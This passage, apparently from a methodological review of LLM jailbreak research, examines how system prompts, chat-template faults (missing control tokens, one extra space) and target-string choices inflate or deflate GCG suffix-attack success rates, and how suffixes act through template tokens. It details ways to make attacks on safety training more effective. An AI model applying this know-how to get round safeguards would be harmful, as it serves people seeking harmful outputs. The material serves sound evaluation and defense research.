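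Park and colleagues also tested ten paraphrases of each personality description on Llama-2-13B to see how much the exact wording matters. The order of the five traits stayed the same, but success rates for paraphrases of one description typically varied by 5 to 8 points around their average. The original agreeable prompt gave 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18%. This variation comes from the wording alone, since the requests and the attack were the same each time. Quoting a system prompt in full is therefore much more useful than describing it.

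### Whether the search saw the prompt

In these persona experiments, the attack was prepared under one prompt and tested under another, whereas Beyer and colleagues used the same setup for both steps. A deliberately harmless test case shows that this difference can determine the result.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple". This can be checked exactly, so judge errors don't affect the results. They wrote a system prompt telling Llama-2-7B-Chat not to output the word whatever the input, and tested it against GCG suffixes. The model avoided the word on 86.3% of questions when the suffixes were optimized without the system prompt, and on 0.7% when they were optimized with it.

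Both numbers describe the same model and the same prompt. The 86.3% shows that suffixes don't transfer well to a prompt that wasn't used in the search, so it isn't evidence that the prompt makes the model hard to attack. Reporting only this figure would make a mismatch between the search and test prompts look like a defense.

The researchers found the same pattern with another defense, which starts the conversation with four questions that the model declines to answer. On a version of Vicuna that they had also trained to avoid the word, this defense stopped every suffix from the earlier search. When GCG started from the earlier suffix and searched with those four exchanges in place, the defense worked on only 6.7% of questions.

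*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* also used an evolutionary search to improve system messages, and some of the resulting messages stopped all 700 test prompts on Llama-2-13B-Chat. However, the prompts came from attacks on the model with other system messages, and nobody searched for new prompts against the improved ones, which is a reason for caution about the result. The search also selected messages only for a low attack success rate, not for keeping the model useful.

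A fresh search doesn't always matter this much. Park and colleagues repeated the random-search attack with each persona in place during the search, and success changed by at most 12 points, falling from 54% to 42%. About 80% of the suffixes were the same as before, so this search seems to adapt little to the system prompt. The attack's hand-written prompt probably accounts for much of its success. The personas also included no instruction to resist, whereas the purple prompt forbade the word the attack was trying to elicit.

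A paper that reports a success rate for an adaptive suffix attack, such as GCG, needs to state which system prompt the model received during the search and which it received during the test.

### A defense that broke only without the template

Kim and colleagues also report a case in which the chat template determined whether a defense worked. They trained three models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, to avoid the word "purple" by showing them pairs of answers with and without it. All three then avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but GCG suffixes still made them say it almost every time. The researchers then trained the models further, adding suffixes to half of the training questions. After this training, the models resisted new suffixes that GCG had found on the earlier versions.

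Running GCG directly on the new models then broke two of them: the defense held on 8.7% of test questions for an instruction-tuned version of the original Llama and on none for Vicuna. Llama 2 did not break. With the template from training in place, attacks using suffixes of 200 tokens, 3,000 steps and a hand-written starting point produced, at best, the word "purple" in unusual capitals, such as "PuRPlE", which the paper's definition does not count.

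They then removed the template during the GCG search, and the defense dropped to 7.7%. This search needed only 1,000 steps and started from the usual exclamation marks, but its suffix was longer, at 300 tokens, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the template. But the researchers write that removing the template was the only way they found to make this model produce the word.

How serious this is for the defense depends on whether the researchers put the template back before testing the suffix on the 285 test questions. The paper states only that the template was absent during the search. If they put it back, the suffix works in an ordinary chat and the defense is broken for everyone; leaving out the template was just a way to find the suffix. If they tested without the template as well, they showed that the model says "purple" when it receives raw text in a format that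 the defense training never covered. A person using the model through a chat interface can't send such text.

The paper's main table lists the 7.7% unmarked alongside the results for the other two models, and only the text and the appendix mention the missing template. A reader of the table would conclude that direct attacks broke all three defenses in the same way. It would be more exact to say that GCG broke two of them in their normal format and broke the third only when the search left out the template.

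A model that resists 3,000 steps of GCG may still be unsafe. The defense training made the search harder on all the models. GCG needed 100 steps to break the instruction-tuned Llama before this training, 500 after the first round, and 2,300 after the second. A longer search or a better starting point might have broken Llama 2 with its template in place.

### A wrong setup or a different attacker

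Leaving out a template or a system prompt is not always a mistake. It can be a fair test of an attacker who has more control than an ordinary user. Three kinds of attacker are worth keeping apart:

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Setup that tests this |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typing into a chat product | Their own messages | The product's template and system prompt, both unchanged |
| A developer building on a hosted model | Their own messages and the system prompt | The normal template, with any system prompt |
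| Someone who has downloaded the weights | Everything | Any setup, including raw text with no template |

Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the weights and the conversation template. This attacker can search for a suffix under any conditions, but can't change the template or system prompt when entering the suffix into someone else's product. An experiment can therefore fairly remove the template during the search, but not during the test.

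Removing the template at test time is also fair if the attacker has the weights and runs the model privately. But that attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, so a suffix that works only without the template adds little danger.

The relevant result on role prompts depends on whether the attacker can choose the system prompt. A user of a tutoring app can't change the app's prompt, so the relevant figure for Llama-2-7B would be the one for that prompt. A developer who wants to break the model can try all 15 role prompts and keep the best, which gives at least the 86% reached with the writing coach prompt. This is another form of many-trial scoring, so a paper that reports the best of several system prompts should also give the number tried.

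A setup is wrong when it doesn't match the attacker that the paper describes. Suppose a paper is about ordinary users of Llama 3.1 in its recommended configuration, but its code leaves out the system message. Going by the results of Beyer and colleagues, it could report an attack success rate of 47% instead of the correct 77%, making the model look much safer than it is. Leaving out the system message is correct for Llama 2, because Meta withdrew that model's safety prompt as the default. Beyer and colleagues followed Meta's recommendations and ran Llama 2 without a system prompt and Llama 3.1 with one. A rule such as "always remove the system prompt" would treat the two models alike but test Llama 3.1 in the wrong configuration.

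Xie and colleagues avoided this problem on Llama 2 by testing both an empty prompt and the old safety prompt, which they printed in full. For Llama 3.1 they used only an empty system prompt and report a success rate of 40.4% with ten suffixes per request. If the missing message affects their attack as it affected GCG, that figure understates the attack's success on the model as Meta recommends running it. But their attack works differently, and "empty" might mean a blank system turn or no system turn at all, so the size of any correction is unknown.

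## Template changes without a suffix, and measurements inside the model

A faulty chat template can make a model answer harmful requests even without a suffix. If an experiment on suffix attacks uses such a template, the fault may account for some of the successes. Two studies altered templates and sent harmful requests without a suffix, so their results show how large that share could be.

### Templates removed or replaced

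Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent all 520 AdvBench requests to chat models, first in the normal template and then in altered ones. They studied eight models but could alter the template on only five, because the interfaces for Claude and Gemini did not allow it. In one condition they left out every control token. In two others they replaced the template with OpenAI's ChatML format or Vicuna's simpler one.

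They scored the answers in two ways. In each cell below, the first number is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled harmful.

| Model | Normal template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | (normal) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% | 10.8% / 4.6% |
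| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.3% / 0.2% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | | 86.2% / 77.7% |

Leaving out the control tokens raised the success rate on all five models. Swapping templates had no consistent effect. It made Vicuna much less safe, barely changed Llama 3, and cut the success rate on Mistral by about half. Mistral may have benefited from a system prompt, since Vicuna's template usually opens with a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant, which Mistral's lacks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over from one template to another. That conclusion fits the results for both Llama models reasonably well, but not those for Vicuna under ChatML or GPT-3.5 under Vicuna's template.

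The two scores are furthest apart for Vicuna without control tokens, where the classifier labeled fewer than half of the non-refusals as harmful. Without turn markers, a model may continue the user's text, which raises the refusal-phrase score even when the output is harmless.

Code for suffix attacks could easily contain a related fault. To compute the loss, the program places the target string after the assistant header. If it then generates an answer from the same input, the model continues from an agreeing opening that it did not write. Jiang and colleagues tested such an opening without a suffix. When they judged success by refusal phrases, the rate rose from 0.4% to 46.0% on Llama 2 and from 1.1% to 92.1% on Llama 3. The 46.0% on Llama 2 is only about ten points below the published results for GCG.

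Jiang and colleagues go further and attribute GCG's success to the same weakness in chat templates. That claim seems too strong. In the standard attack the assistant's turn is empty, and the suffix has to make the model generate the opening words of agreement itself. Both methods exploit the model's tendency to continue as it began, but a suffix that works inside a correct template does not depend on a template fault.

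The issue persists in more recent models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) evaluated 32 open models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identifies a safety risk in interfaces that accept raw text and in features that let users write the start of the answer.

### One extra space

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that a single extra space at the end of Vicuna-7B's template, just before the answer, often made the model comply with harmful requests. They discovered this through an error in another experiment. They then tested the same change in 14 open models on 100 AdvBench requests each, and judged the responses by searching for refusal phrases.

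| Model | Normal template | One extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B (original) | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
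| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The changes for MPT and Falcon are small enough to be chance, but most of the others are far too large for that. On Vicuna-7B, the extra space alone matches the 99% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG. A lab whose code added this space by mistake could report near-perfect success for a suffix attack on Vicuna even if its suffixes did nothing. The same code would give sensible results on Llama 2, so testing it there would not expose the problem. A comparison of the two models would also exaggerate how much safer Llama 2 is.

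The researchers read 80 of the answers by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 74. In the 2024 version of their paper, they list the kinds of error they found, including harmless text, refusals in other languages and gibberish. They also say that an engineer can easily add an extra space by mistake and that the error is hard to catch, particularly in a long template. Poor documentation adds to the risk, since only four of the eight models in that version came with a paper describing the template used in training.

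The extra space did not raise the success rate on either of two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other single characters raised it to as much as 33% on Claude (from 0%) and 58% on GPT-3.5 (from 19%).

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to tokenization. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space is rarely its own token. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was a number 53% of the time with Falcon's tokenizer and at least 96% of the time with the other five tokenizers. A lone space might therefore lead the model to start a numbered list instead of a refusal. With the extra space, Vicuna-7B began 82% of its answers with a number, Mistral 97% and Guanaco-7B 98%, while none of them did so without it. But numbered lists may not be the whole explanation, because the space also raised the rates for ChatGLM and the original Llama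 by 54 and 91 points, and neither model began its answers with a number.

Llama 2 normally generates a space as the first token of every answer, and the researchers suspected that this protects it. To test this, they fine-tuned Vicuna-7B twice on the same 1,000 instructions, once with the original answers and once with a space before each answer. The extra space in the template then broke the first version on 99% of requests and the second on 23%. Only the added spaces differed between the two training sets, so this is good evidence that such training protects Vicuna-7B, but only indirect evidence that the same explanation holds for Llama 2. Other characters still broke the version trained with spaces.

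### The control run

Suppose a researcher tests a suffix attack on 50 requests, using a template with a fault they haven't noticed, and 30 succeed. The researcher will report a success rate of 60%. If they send the same requests through the same template without the suffix, 18 succeed, or 36%. The suffix therefore adds a net 12 successes, or 24 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is roughly 5 to 43 points if we treat the runs as independent.

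As in Beyer and colleagues' template comparison, the totals do not show which requests changed outcome. The suffix may have made the model answer as few as 12 requests it would otherwise have refused, or as many as 30. If it was 30, the suffix also made the model refuse all 18 requests it would otherwise have answered.

The 36% is useful mainly as a warning. If the model normally refuses almost every plain harmful request, a rate that high points to a mistake in the setup. The 24-point gain is not a reliable estimate of what the suffix would achieve in a correct template, because a template fault and an attack can reinforce each other. Jiang and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored by refusal phrases, include a case where this happened:

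| Attack | Normal template | No control tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 17.1% |
| GCG | 41.5% | 55.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 9.0% | 99.2% |

For GCG, subtracting the control run's success rate happens to give similar results with and without the control tokens. The attack adds 41 points with them and 38 without. GPTFuzzer, which rewrites whole prompts, adds fewer than 9 points with the tokens but 82 without them. A control run can reveal a fault in the template, but the researcher still has to repair it and repeat the attack.

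In the table, GCG without control tokens succeeded on 55.4% of requests, almost the same as the 56% Zou and colleagues published. A researcher trying to reproduce their result could mistake this match for confirmation and never notice that the control tokens were missing.

The no-suffix control is worth running even when the template is correct. Falcon-7B complied with 73% of plain requests in its normal template, so an 80% attack success rate on that model would be weak evidence that the suffix works.

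A run with no suffix doesn't rule out the possibility that any added text would have changed the outcome. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* shows that adding neutral instructions can make models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. Random suffixes of the same length as the optimized one control for this effect. If the attack had 250 tries per request, the control should try 250 random suffixes so that the scores can be compared fairly. Repeating the plain request doesn't provide this control when the model always takes the most probable next token, because it will give the same answer every time.

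### Why the last template tokens matter

A model computes the first token of its answer from its internal state at the last token of the input, which in a chat format belongs to the template. Attention lets the computation at this token use information from earlier tokens. The request, the system prompt and the suffix can influence how the answer begins only through the information that reaches the final template tokens.

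In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's recognition of harm is distinct from its tendency to refuse. They compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole input. They chose these positions after noticing that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. This drop in refusals agrees with the ChatBug results.

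They then altered the internal states directly. Pushing them in one direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them in another tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harmfulness. Because these are interventions, they support the causal claim that judging harmfulness and refusing are at least partly separate in the models tested. A template fault might therefore stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

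In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a safety-trained model refuses depends too heavily on information gathered in the template region. They also report that detaching the safety mechanism from the template can make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Training can also weaken the link between the template and refusal. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples with altered templates, the attack success rate without control tokens fell from 90.6% to zero after 20 passes through the data. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. After five passes the model was already safe without control tokens, but attacks using ChatML, another unfamiliar format, still succeeded 35.3% of the time.

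### Blocking the path from suffix to template

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether GCG suffixes work through the template tokens. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, taking some from finished searches and others from intermediate steps. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts, from which they sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks.

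For each jailbreak, they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer, and checked whether the attack still worked. Blocking the path to the template tokens before the answer consistently made the attacks fail, while blocking the other paths did so only occasionally.

This result partly follows from the experiment's design. The template tokens come directly after the suffix, so blocking this path leaves the last input token with no information about the suffix's contents. The model then computes the first token of its answer much as it would without the suffix, so a refusal is expected.

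In a second version of the experiment, the researchers supplied an agreeing opening, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. The model could still attend directly to the suffix while generating the rest. For most suffixes, blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail, and no other path mattered as much. The suffix must therefore pass on something through the template tokens that affects more than the answer's opening words.

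Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one failed and one successful attack for the same request, and copied the attention layers' output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This alone made most of the failed attacks succeed. Together, the two experiments give strong causal evidence that, on this model, GCG works largely through the last few tokens before the answer.

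They found weaker, correlational evidence when they asked why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. For each of 350 suffixes, they measured how much the suffix contributed to the attention output at the last template token. In the layer where the relationship was strongest, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests the suffix worked on (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62. Strong influence on the template may make a suffix effective, or some other property of the suffix may cause both.

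Weakening the influence directly is a better test. The researchers scaled down the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens. They had assembled the test prompts so that 60% worked before this change. After it, 9% worked on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points. This extends the causal evidence to three models, but the main analysis still covers one small model and one kind of attack.

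None of these experiments changed the template itself. They make it plausible that a suffix found with one template will often fail with another, because the tokens it acts through are different, but they do not measure how often that happens.

### Attention to the system prompt

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, report that attacks tend to be less effective when a model attends more to a system prompt meant to keep it safe. During GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they measured last-layer attention from the answer tokens to the system prompt, the request and the suffix. As the search went on, attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate. Attention to the system prompt and the request generally fell, especially in the first 50 steps.

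These are correlations over the course of a search, so anything else that changes steadily as the suffix improves would show a similar pattern. For the finding about the system prompt, it is also unclear what text the "system" measurement covers, because the main experiments ran the Llama models with no system prompt, according to the paper's appendix.

Wang and colleagues tested one part of the idea by changing the GCG loss so that the search also favored suffixes that attract more attention. As judged by GPT-4, success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 48% to 58%. With 100 requests, a difference of this size on one model could be chance, but the rate rose on all seven models in the main comparison. If each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would move in the same direction only 1 time in 64. This supports a causal role for attention to the suffix,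 but it does not show that attention to a system prompt protects a model, since the researchers did not manipulate that separately.

One of their results doesn't fit the simple theory that attacks succeed more often when the model's attention on the request is lower. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts, left Llama 2 with much less attention on the request than the modified GCG did, yet it succeeded on only 35% of requests. The researchers suggest that a model with too little attention on the request produces irrelevant text.

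The appendix reports a repeat of the Llama experiments with Meta's old safety prompt in place. With the prompt, ordinary GCG succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 48% without it, and on 56% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 47%. But the runs with the prompt lasted 1,000 steps instead of 500, because the search needed longer to converge. The success rates alone therefore don't show that the prompt gave the 7B model almost no protection or made the 13B model easier to attack.

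## Controlled experiments on the target string

The difficulty of a GCG search depends on what the model usually writes right after the template's last token. This varies between models, and even a single space can make the search easier or harder.

### The leading space

Llama 2 normally starts its answers with a space token, so a target that begins directly with "Sure" requires an opening the model almost never produces, even for harmless questions.

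An invented example shows how much omitting a leading space from the target can add to the loss. Suppose that right after the assistant header a model writes the space with probability 0.99 and "Sure" with probability 0.001, and that after the space it writes "Sure" with probability 0.2. A target that begins with "Sure" adds −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, to the loss (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A target that begins with the space adds 0.01 nats for the space and 1.6 for "Sure". The first target's loss therefore starts 5.3 nats higher for a reason unrelated to refusal, and the suffix has to overcome odds of 990 to 1 in favor of the space before the model will open with "Sure".

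The 6.9-nat penalty is easy to overlook when a program reports the mean loss per token. AdvBench targets average about 18 tokens, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, so the penalty would raise that mean by about 0.4 nats.

The same researchers noticed that the official GCG code ignores Llama 2's space. In February 2024 they measured what adding it to the target was worth, using 50 AdvBench requests and the verbatim-target rate:

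| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 56% | 56% |
| Plain GCG, space added to the target | 62% | 76% |

With the space, GCG succeeded on three more requests at 500 steps, which could easily be chance, and on ten more at 1,000 steps, which is less likely to be chance (z is about 2.1). GCG also kept improving after step 500 with the space, so its plateau at 56% without it may have come partly from a badly chosen target.

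The paper also states that the space raises GCG's success rate from 56% to 80%. That is misleading, because the 80% belongs to an improved attack, GCG++, which includes other changes. It skips suffixes it has already tried and makes sure that every step tests a full 512 candidates. It can also use a different loss, called CW, which penalizes a target token only while some other token scores about as high or higher. The researchers ran GCG++ with and without the space on three models for 500 steps:

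| Model | Loss | No space | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Cross-entropy | 78% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CW | 64% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | Cross-entropy | 90% | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | CW | 96% | 84% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Cross-entropy | 76% | 54% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | CW | 80% | 36% |

With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the other improvements had brought the attack's success rate on Llama 2 to 78%, and adding the space made it succeed on one more request. Across the two tables, the space raises the success rate on this one model by 2 to 20 points, depending on the rest of the attack and the length of the search.

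The space weakened the attack on the other two models. With cross-entropy, success on Vicuna-7B fell from 90% to 22%. A benchmark that put a space before every target would rank Vicuna as the safest of the three models, although GCG normally breaks it most easily.

Part of Vicuna's fall may come from the scoring. The search optimizes for the target string, and the verbatim-target rate is measured against that same string, so changing it also changes what counts as success. If Vicuna complied but left out the space, a strict comparison would record a failure.

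Beyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a classifier to judge the answers. They ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 250 steps, with Meta's template, no system prompt and the first 100 HarmBench requests. The many-trial ASR was 91% with the space token in the target and 63% without it. The loss also fell much faster with the space, to less than half the level of the other run. The 28-point gap is far too large to be chance (z is about 4.7), though each condition again had only one run.

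The size of this effect can't be compared directly with the earlier results because the requests, scoring and system prompt all differ. Sitawarin and colleagues print Meta's long safety prompt in an appendix as the system message for Llama 2, so this is what they meant by the "default" prompt. Omitting the prompt therefore can't explain why their 56% matches the original GCG result.

Even so, both experiments show that a missing space can make Llama 2 look safer than it is. The error is hard to spot because software often removes such spaces when it turns tokens back into text, so correct and incorrect runs print the same words. Beyer and colleagues therefore urge developers to compare the model's answer with the target token by token.

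### One opening out of many

A correctly spaced target is still only one of many ways to begin a compliant answer. Sitawarin and colleagues express the quantity that an attacker actually wants to maximize as a sum over every answer y that the model could give to the input x:

P(success | x) = Σ P(success | y) · P(y | x)

GCG replaces this sum with the probability of a single opening. It ignores all other openings and the chance that an answer with the chosen opening is useless.

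To see how this can mislead the search, take the imaginary model that refuses geography questions and two candidate suffixes, A and B. The answers fall into four groups by their opening, with invented probabilities:

| Opening | Chance that the answer then names the city | Probability with A | Probability with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is the capital of France" | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "The capital of France is" | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
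| "Here's the answer" | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A refusal | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The full sum gives a success rate of about 40% for suffix A and 84% for suffix B. But the GCG loss is 0.69 for A and 2.30 for B, so the search keeps A and discards B.

Real attacks on GPT-3.5 resemble suffix B. Only 6 of the 37 successful jailbreaks described earlier repeated the target, and Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the openings the model used might make better targets. "Sure" was often not among the five most probable first tokens in normal use.

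Switching from the verbatim criterion to human judgment can also change which model looks safer. The simplest version of their black-box attack, which doesn't fine-tune a second model, produced the exact target on 38% of requests to Llama 2 and 28% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Human readers found harmful answers on 48% of requests for Llama 2 and 78% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore looks slightly safer under the verbatim criterion, by only five requests, but clearly less safe under human judgment.

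Newer models often have the opposite problem, producing the target but no useful answer after it. For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labeled 800 answers from GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. About 90% of the attacks failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but gave answers that stopped after the opening or did not do what the request asked, such as a reply that turned the request into a joke about gardening.

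As the loss fell, refusals became less common, but these empty answers replaced them, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then wrote the target at the start of the answer and let the models continue. This eliminated outright refusals, but most of the answers were still incomplete or irrelevant. Finding a better suffix for the same target would therefore not have helped much.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that prefix-based checks substantially overestimate GCG's success compared with GPT-4o's judgment of the answers. On GPT-3.5 in 2023, looking for the exact target underestimated success. Checking the opening of a response can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on the model and how strict the check is.

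The target usually repeats the request, so it can also contain words that a refusal-phrase check matches. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, give an example in which the target contains the word "illegally", so the check counts a compliant answer as a refusal.

### The same target on 25 models

Using "Sure, here's" as the target for every model would at least be fair if it were an equally natural opening for all of them. To test this, Beyer and colleagues gave 25 open models a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model. They then measured the loss of a HarmBench-style target ("Sure, here's a blog post that explains…") without any attack.

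The loss for the first token alone ranged up to about 30 nats, or a probability of about one in ten trillion. It was lowest for Llama-2-7B-Chat and highest for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra safety training called circuit breakers. There was no reason for a refusal, so the differences come mainly from the models' usual styles of answering.

Beyer and colleagues note that many of the safety-focused models had extremely high losses, and suggest that their training data contained similar affirmative openings. That may be true of some, but it can't be the main explanation for the model with the highest loss, which has circuit breakers. Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the second-highest loss, both for the first token and for the whole target, so most of the difficulty existed before the circuit breakers were added. Safety-trained versions of Phi-3 and Llama 2 were among the models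 with lower losses.

The test used only one request, so the exact order means little, but the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 matters when comparing them. With the standard target, a search on Llama 3 has to change the model's style as well as stop it from refusing, so a low success rate could reflect either difficulty.

### Targets chosen for each model

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the target's opening words affect GCG's success on Llama 3, which usually begins its responses with "Here". They changed only "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets and ran GCG again. The new targets consistently led to lower final losses and higher success rates, which is good evidence that the original wording had made the attack less effective.

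They then automated the choice of target for each model and request:

1. Versions of the models without safety training write compliant answers, and the probabilities of the model under attack steer their choice of words. The openings of these answers become candidate targets.
2. For each candidate, the program computes its loss on the model under attack before any optimization. It also has the model continue from the candidate 25 times, and a judge decides how many of the continuations are harmful.
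3. A weighted score combines the two measurements and selects one target, or four.

The score strongly favors openings that lead to harmful answers over openings that are easy to produce. It gives the logarithm of the harmful share a weight of 20, so halving this share worsens the score as much as adding about 14 nats of loss.

With four targets, the search minimizes the negative logarithm of their summed probability, which brings the objective closer to the full sum over answers. The table gives the results for 20-token suffixes after 1,000 steps on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over four runs. Each run tested only the suffix with the lowest loss.

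| Model | Standard target | One selected target | Four selected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The abstract gives a larger improvement for Llama 3, from 14% to 80%. That result comes from a different attack, in which GCG generated the entire 40-token prompt, without the original request. The best comparable result for a suffix attack on Llama 3 is an increase from 16% to 70%, with 40-token suffixes.

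Changes in the types of failure help explain why the new targets worked. On Llama 3, a single selected target raised success by 42 points. Refusals fell by 22 points and incomplete answers by 18, so both the ease of producing the target and the quality of what followed it mattered. On Gemma 2, refusals rose from 4% to 17%, but answers that missed the point fell from 68% to 35%. The new targets were probably harder for Gemma 2 to produce, but more useful when it produced them.

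The same judge helped to select the targets and then scored the attacks, so targets that exploited its mistakes would have had an advantage. Zhu and colleagues also scored the answers with three other judges and found similar relative improvements, so this advantage probably does not explain most of the gain.

### Changing the loss or dropping the target

Other researchers have kept the standard target but changed the loss. In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps during a GCG search and found that the suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful one. This is weak evidence on its own, because among 50 similar suffixes, the one with the lowest loss would often not be the most successful even if loss and success were closely related.

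They blame the averaging of the loss over all target tokens, which can hide an improbable first token. Consider two suffixes and an 18-token target. With the first suffix, the first token, "Sure", has a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.99, for an average loss of 0.27. With the second, every token has a probability of 0.75, for an average loss of 0.29. The search would select the first suffix because its loss is lower, although the model would almost never begin the target. With the second suffix, a model that always picks the most probable token would write the whole target.

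Their remedy gives early tokens more weight, with the weights falling smoothly from about 1 at the start of the target to 0.5 at the end. However, the printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight, so when you take logarithms, the weights only add a constant, which has no effect on the search. To work as intended, the weights have to multiply the log-probabilities, which is presumably what the code does.

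The second change adds a penalty for refusal phrases. If a refusal token has probability q, the penalty is −log(1 − q), which is near zero when a refusal is unlikely and grows quickly as q approaches one. The combined attack clearly outperformed GCG on Llama 2, but on Vicuna and Mistral both attacks succeeded almost every time.

A search that suppresses refusal phrases has an advantage if the judge only looks for those phrases. Zhou and colleagues also used HarmBench's classifier, and the improvement on Llama 2 held. But because their attack combines the two changes, the comparison with GCG does not show how much each contributed.

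*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed string with a target that is based on the model's current answer and changes during the search. The method, NTA, alternates between two steps. It first adjusts a numerical representation of the answer so that a safety classifier rates it as more unsafe, with a penalty for moving too far from what the model wrote. It then adjusts the suffix to bring the model's output closer to this new target.

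They compared NTA with GCG and AdvPrefix on 100 AdvBench requests. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the GPTFuzzer classifier's score first and the HarmBench classifier's second:

| Attack | 100 steps | Each attack's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% / 24% | 51% / 41% |
| AdvPrefix | 40% / 17% | 67% / 74% |
| NTA | 95% / 97% | 95% / 97% |

The first two rows come from a different group's test of AdvPrefix. Its targets did no better than the standard one after 100 steps, but much better at default settings. They also did much better at default settings on the other four models, with both classifiers. The slow start would make sense if the selection favors openings that are useful but hard to produce. The result of comparing targets can therefore depend on how long the search runs.

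The size of NTA's lead is less certain. GPTFuzzer both guided NTA's search and scored the results, while HarmBench's classifier only scored them. Three commercial models that also played no part in the search gave NTA lower scores on Llama 3. GPT-4o judged 82% of NTA's attacks successful, compared with 43% of GCG's. The figures were 64% and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 56% and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. NTA's lead over GCG thus ranges from 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on the judge.

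The baseline also looks weak. At default settings, GCG succeeded on only 28% or 21% of requests to Vicuna-7B, depending on the classifier, compared with 99% in the original paper. Huang and colleagues attribute low baseline scores to stronger safety training in the models they tested and stricter settings for generating responses. The first reason can hardly apply to Vicuna, which is one of the easiest models to break. Another possible cause is that their GCG runs stopped as soon as an answer contained no refusal phrase, so a search could end on a nonsensical answer.

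### Requests paired with the wrong target

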